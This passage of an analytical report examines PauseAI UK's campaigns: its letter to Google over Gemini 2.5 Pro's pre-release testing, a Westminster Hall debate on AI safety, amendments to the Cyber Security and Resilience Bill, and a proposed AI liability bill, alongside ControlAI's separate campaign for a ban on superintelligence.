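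This reasoning relies on a safety margin. Google tests its models at intervals and sets its alert thresholds well below the levels it considers dangerous. If one model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests will stay under the dangerous level. This is sensible if progress is steady, but it would let Google release a model before finishing that model's own tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but stayed below the dangerous level. It is unclear whether Google had finished the model's tests by 25 March.

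Paragraph I is even weaker on outside testing. Google only had to consider external results "as appropriate", and it had not promised AISI access to every model before release. The letter obscures this by listing tests before deployment and input from independent evaluators as a single promise. But Google's own rule is to seek outside testing for its most capable models with the largest jumps in ability, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly one of those. The outside testing that Google describes in *Gemini 2.5* focused on a version dated 6 May, six weeks after the model's public release. Google hasn't shown that any outsider tested the model before release, though it hasn't ruled that out.

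Giving AISI the model late defeats much of the purpose of government testing, which is to find dangers while a company can still hold the model back. Access had been a problem before. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment, but three had reportedly not done so by April 2024. PauseAI's charge that Google violated the spirit of paragraph I is therefore justified, but the best evidence for it is the late access, which Google confirmed only in response to the letter.

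### Did the campaign change Google's behaviour?

That admission is the best-supported effect of the campaign. Google had not answered Fortune's question about AISI in April, or a media request on the same point before TIME covered the letter. It answered when 60 politicians were about to accuse it in public. TIME's reporters deserve some of the credit, but they had a story to report because of the letter.

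Miller's 2026 review of the chapter's work notes a larger change a couple of months after the letter, when Google gave AISI access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before deployment. Miller calls this notable, but his only evidence for a connection is the order of events. Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, so it may have returned to an older practice after making an exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may also have agreed to the access before the letter appeared. The letter asked Google only to disclose who tested its models and when, not to give AISI earlier access. An account from Google or AISI of when and why they arranged the access would be much better evidence than the timing.

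Google replied in August but met none of the three requests in full. It offered no new definition of deployment and no timetable for future reports. It named AISI and three other testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not give the exact dates of their tests. It is unclear whether Google has done better with its 2026 models. Early access for AISI would not be enough, because Google would also have to name each model's outside testers, date their tests and commit to a schedule for its safety reports. Miller does not claim in the review that Google has done any of this.

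## What has PauseAI UK asked of Parliament, and what has it obtained?

PauseAI UK has asked Parliament for rules on reporting AI failures in essential services, and for a law making AI developers liable for severe harm. Both are much smaller demands than a pause. The chapter helped bring about a debate, and an MP tabled amendments using its wording, but none of its proposals appears to have become law.

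### The missing AI bill

Britain has no general AI law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models, but ministers have repeatedly declined to give a date for it. They told the Lords in November 2025 and the Commons in January 2026 that they do not speculate about future legislation, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) and Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Westminster Brief also records that when an MP asked where the bill was, the minister replied that the government had delivered 75% of its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to spread the use of AI.

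*Part 1*, a guide to British AI regulation by the law firm RPC, notes that a private member's bill to create an AI authority got no further than its first reading in the Lords in March 2025. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's programme, included a Regulating for Growth Bill that would create "sandbox" powers, which let businesses try out products under relaxed rules. It is unclear whether Andy Burnham's government, in office by late 2026, will revive the AI bill. Haigh's offer in September to work with international partners did not commit ministers to any new domestic law.

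### Emails, green cards and a film

The chapter's basic method is to get constituents to meet their MPs. Its website has a tool that takes 60 seconds to produce an email asking for a meeting, and the chapter encourages local groups to bring as many members as possible to these meetings. Staff also write briefings, including one for MPs that summarises existing AI safety laws. They leave drafting treaties to organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety non-profit.

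The chapter planned to take volunteers to Parliament on 23 June 2026 to lobby for its liability campaign. PauseAI UK (2026) told them to book meetings in advance or, failing that, to fill in a "green card", a request that staff carry to an MP in the chamber. Twelve people had registered by May, enough to reach at most twelve of the 650 MPs as constituents, though more may have registered later. It is unclear how many meetings took place.

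An earlier event in Parliament was also small. In October 2025 the chapter screened Michaël Trazzi's documentary about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed. Miller spoke beforehand about the lobbying against the bill. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* (2025) reported that volunteers and MPs attended, without giving numbers. When a commenter pressed him, Miller said he believed the audience had included two MPs, one peer and four or five parliamentary staff.

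### The Westminster Hall debate

On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety for 90 minutes in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. PauseAI UK says it proposed the debate, helped to organise it and sent a memo to every MP beforehand. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), MPs cannot vote on the topic of a Westminster Hall debate, so this one could not change the law or bind the government. But a minister has to reply, which puts the government's position on record.

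Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened the debate. He thanked Miller and Bostock, among others, for helping him prepare, and urged MPs to read PauseAI's briefing. He quoted leading scientists on the danger of losing control of AI, and complained that the law regulates a sandwich more heavily than an AI company. He asked for an AI bill with cross-party support and perhaps a dedicated select committee, but not for a pause.

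Miller believes that Mohamed, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and Shockat Adam, another independent, all used the chapter's notes. In his review, he also says the chapter drafted some of the speeches. Mohamed's thanks support the claim in his case. For Lake and Adam, the only evidence is Miller's word and the content of their speeches, transcribed on Westminster Brief.

Adam's speech partly fits the claim. He warned that intense lobbying had killed California's bill and that Britain would face the same kind of lobbying, which was the lesson of the October screening. But he also told MPs that the question was "not whether to halt its progression" but how to make AI safe. If he was using PauseAI UK's notes, he left out its main demand or disagreed with it.

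Lake came much closer, calling for a global prohibition on superintelligence until people can understand and control it, and challenging the government to bring the United States and China to a summit on safety. PauseAI's pause would start earlier, with frontier models well short of superintelligence. Lake attributed the idea of a prohibition to the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. ControlAI, a separate group that campaigns against superintelligence, also lists him as a supporter in its *Campaign Statement*, so he may not have got the idea from PauseAI UK.

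Most of the other MPs, who had three minutes each, talked about chatbots, deepfakes, jobs or copyright. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, wanted compulsory testing of frontier models before release. She also doubted the government's view that AI companies were keeping to international agreements. The chapter had made the same complaint about compliance in its letter to Hassabis. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, argued that regulating a technology was like regulating the wheel instead of the car, and that the law should deal with how people use AI.

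The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, largely agreed with Wrigley. He said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI at the point of use, where laws on data protection, equality, competition and online safety already apply. Parallel Parliament also records him telling Lake that Britain was working with allies and leading discussions at the G7, the OECD and the UN. He offered neither a summit nor a prohibition, and would not say when an AI bill might come. Regulating at the point of use works well for a hiring tool that discriminates, but it does little about PauseAI UK's greatest worry, that a company could lose control of a model, because that could happen before the model has any customers.

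### The cyber bill

A month later the chapter tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government did intend to pass. The bill updates the 2018 rules under which providers of essential services, such as energy and water, report serious cyber incidents to their regulators. In written evidence to the committee of MPs examining the bill, PauseAI UK (2026) argued that these rules could miss a new kind of AI failure.

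Suppose an AI system that helps run a power network fails unexpectedly. The operator judges whether the incident is serious by how many people it disrupted, for how long and over how wide an area. The operator may not have to report a small disruption, and the regulator may record a large one as an ordinary outage. Either way, another operator using the same model might later suffer the same failure.

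The chapter proposed three changes to prevent this:

- Operators would have to consider whether an incident involved a type of AI failure new to their sector, even if they had contained it.
- Their reports would have to describe the AI system and its part in the incident.
- The national cyber incident response team would have to pass the technical details of incidents materially involving AI to AISI within 72 hours, so that AISI could look for patterns and warn others.

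Miller has described the proposal as a way for AISI to learn of cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways. Its text would also cover an AI system that breaks down without being attacked.

Its weak point is the word "new", because a water company can't easily know what has already gone wrong at every other water company. Under the chapter's plan, regulators would keep a shared register of known failures, and operators would report an incident when in doubt. That would give AISI more information, but it would also create more paperwork than the "minimal additional burden" predicted in the chapter for the response team.

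Mohamed tabled the proposal almost word for word as eight linked amendments. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records the committee's debate on them on 5 February. Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, introduced the amendments but had not discussed them with Mohamed. He interpreted them as a way to record when AI had been responsible for a security breach or for an incident within an operator's own systems, but he spent most of his speech on attackers who use AI. Nobody present made the chapter's argument for the amendments. Narayan replied that the bill did not single out any other source of risk and that naming AI would give it undue priority. Spencer withdrew the first amendment without a vote.

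Narayan is right that the other criteria are neutral about causes, but that doesn't solve the problem the chapter described. According to Parallel Parliament, he told an MP in March that operators would have to report AI failures that met the threshold for a reportable incident, just as they would any other failure. A novel failure that does little damage may not meet that threshold, and a report to a regulator does not automatically reach AISI.

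By the time the bill returned to the whole Commons on 16 June, only the third change remained in the proposal. In the version that Westminster Brief reproduces, the response team would also decide for itself whether AI was materially involved. This modest request asked nothing more of operators, but it was not among the three amendments put to a vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs appear to have passed the bill without it. The proposal may have had another chance in the Lords, as UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists letters between a minister and the Lords' Constitution Committee as late as 30 October. It is unclear whether any peer took up the chapter's proposal.

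### Making developers pay

In mid-2026 the chapter launched a campaign for an AI liability bill, which Miller considers the most useful AI law that Britain could realistically pass soon. The bill would make AI companies legally responsible when their models enable "critical harms", such as attacks on national infrastructure or biological threats. The chapter's example is a hacker who, it says, used commercially available AI in February 2026 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal the personal data of 195 million people. The chapter argues that developers would take more care over what their models can do if they had to pay for such damage.

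At present, a British victim of a similar attack would probably struggle to recover anything from the developer. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts under one of England's most senior judges, has prepared a statement on how English law applies to unintended harm caused by AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce concludes that a developer is highly likely to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen that kind of act. When a criminal misuses the system, the developer is unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or the developer should have prevented the misuse and failed to. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the case has to be for the developer to be liable. Frontier models are very general, so the chapter's bill would make the most difference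 when somebody misuses one.

Opponents can argue that judges will adapt the existing law as cases arise. That is broadly the taskforce's view, as another law firm, A&O Shearman, presents it. The taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a court would hold a developer responsible for creating a source of danger, but that would not reassure many victims or worry many companies. But Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, says in CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) that it needs to be easier to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay. He said this while welcoming the taskforce's work, and was not endorsing PauseAI UK's bill.

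A harder objection is about fairness. The law does not usually make the maker of a general-purpose tool pay for a stranger's crime, and a developer that took every reasonable precaution might feel entitled to the same treatment. PauseAI UK's summary of its demand leaves unclear whether such a developer would still have to pay. The bill might add little to the present law if reasonable care is a defence, but without that defence developers might withdraw useful products from Britain or keep them closed.

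Liability also works least well for the disasters PauseAI UK fears most. Once damages exceed everything a company owns, a worse disaster costs it nothing more, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. The bill is better suited to large hacks and other disasters that a society can survive.

Miller said in his review that the chapter was assembling a coalition of organisations to support the bill, but did not name them. It is unclear who has joined, or whether any MP has agreed to introduce the bill.

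### ControlAI's separate campaign

PauseAI UK and ControlAI approach many of the same politicians, so it is easy to mistake ControlAI's work for PauseAI UK's. ControlAI lists more than 100 parliamentarians who support binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. They include Lake and Dodds, as well as Des Browne and Beeban Kidron, who both signed the letter to Hassabis.

In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due to propose a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that ControlAI had drafted the bill and that bills without government backing rarely become law. More than 70 parliamentarians also made an appeal on AI that month. It is unclear who organised the appeal, and PauseAI UK's earlier letter is not enough reason to credit the group with it.

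The two groups' work also overlapped on the cyber bill. PauseAI UK had told the committee that the most important gap was that operators had no duty to be able to switch off a compromised AI system and keep services running without it. Sobel proposed a different remedy, a "last-resort" power for ministers to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them during an emergency. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists Lake and Mohamed among its sponsors. MPs did not vote on the amendment either.

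### Why ask for less than a pause?

PauseAI UK says it campaigns on smaller measures because they reduce the risks from AI directly and give the chapter influence and credibility that it can use later. In its evidence on the cyber bill, for example, the chapter introduced itself by citing the letter to Hassabis and the December debate. It then argued that Google's failure to give AISI early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that voluntary information-sharing was not enough.

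This has worked best with Mohamed. After the debate he tabled the chapter's amendments, and he asked the chapter for suggestions when he was chosen to put oral questions to ministers. Lake stayed in touch but did not table the amendments. One cooperative MP can get a proposal onto the order paper, but Mohamed is an independent and has no party to vote with him.

The chapter says there are often strong short-term incentives to water down its demands, and that having its main policy in its name protects it against this. So far it has been open about that policy. In its evidence on the cyber bill, it said that it advocates pausing frontier AI, and when Kendall rejected a pause, PauseAI quoted Miller calling on Britain to lead an international agreement. A more likely problem is that politicians will accept its smaller proposals but not the pause, as Adam seems to have done.

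ControlAI's record also casts some doubt on the need to start small. It asked for a ban on superintelligence, which is much closer to a pause than PauseAI UK's requests are, and still found an MP from the governing party to propose it. ControlAI may have had more staff or better contacts, and its bill had little chance of becoming law. But PauseAI UK's smaller requests have not become law either, so they would be worthwhile mainly if they won over MPs who later support a pause.
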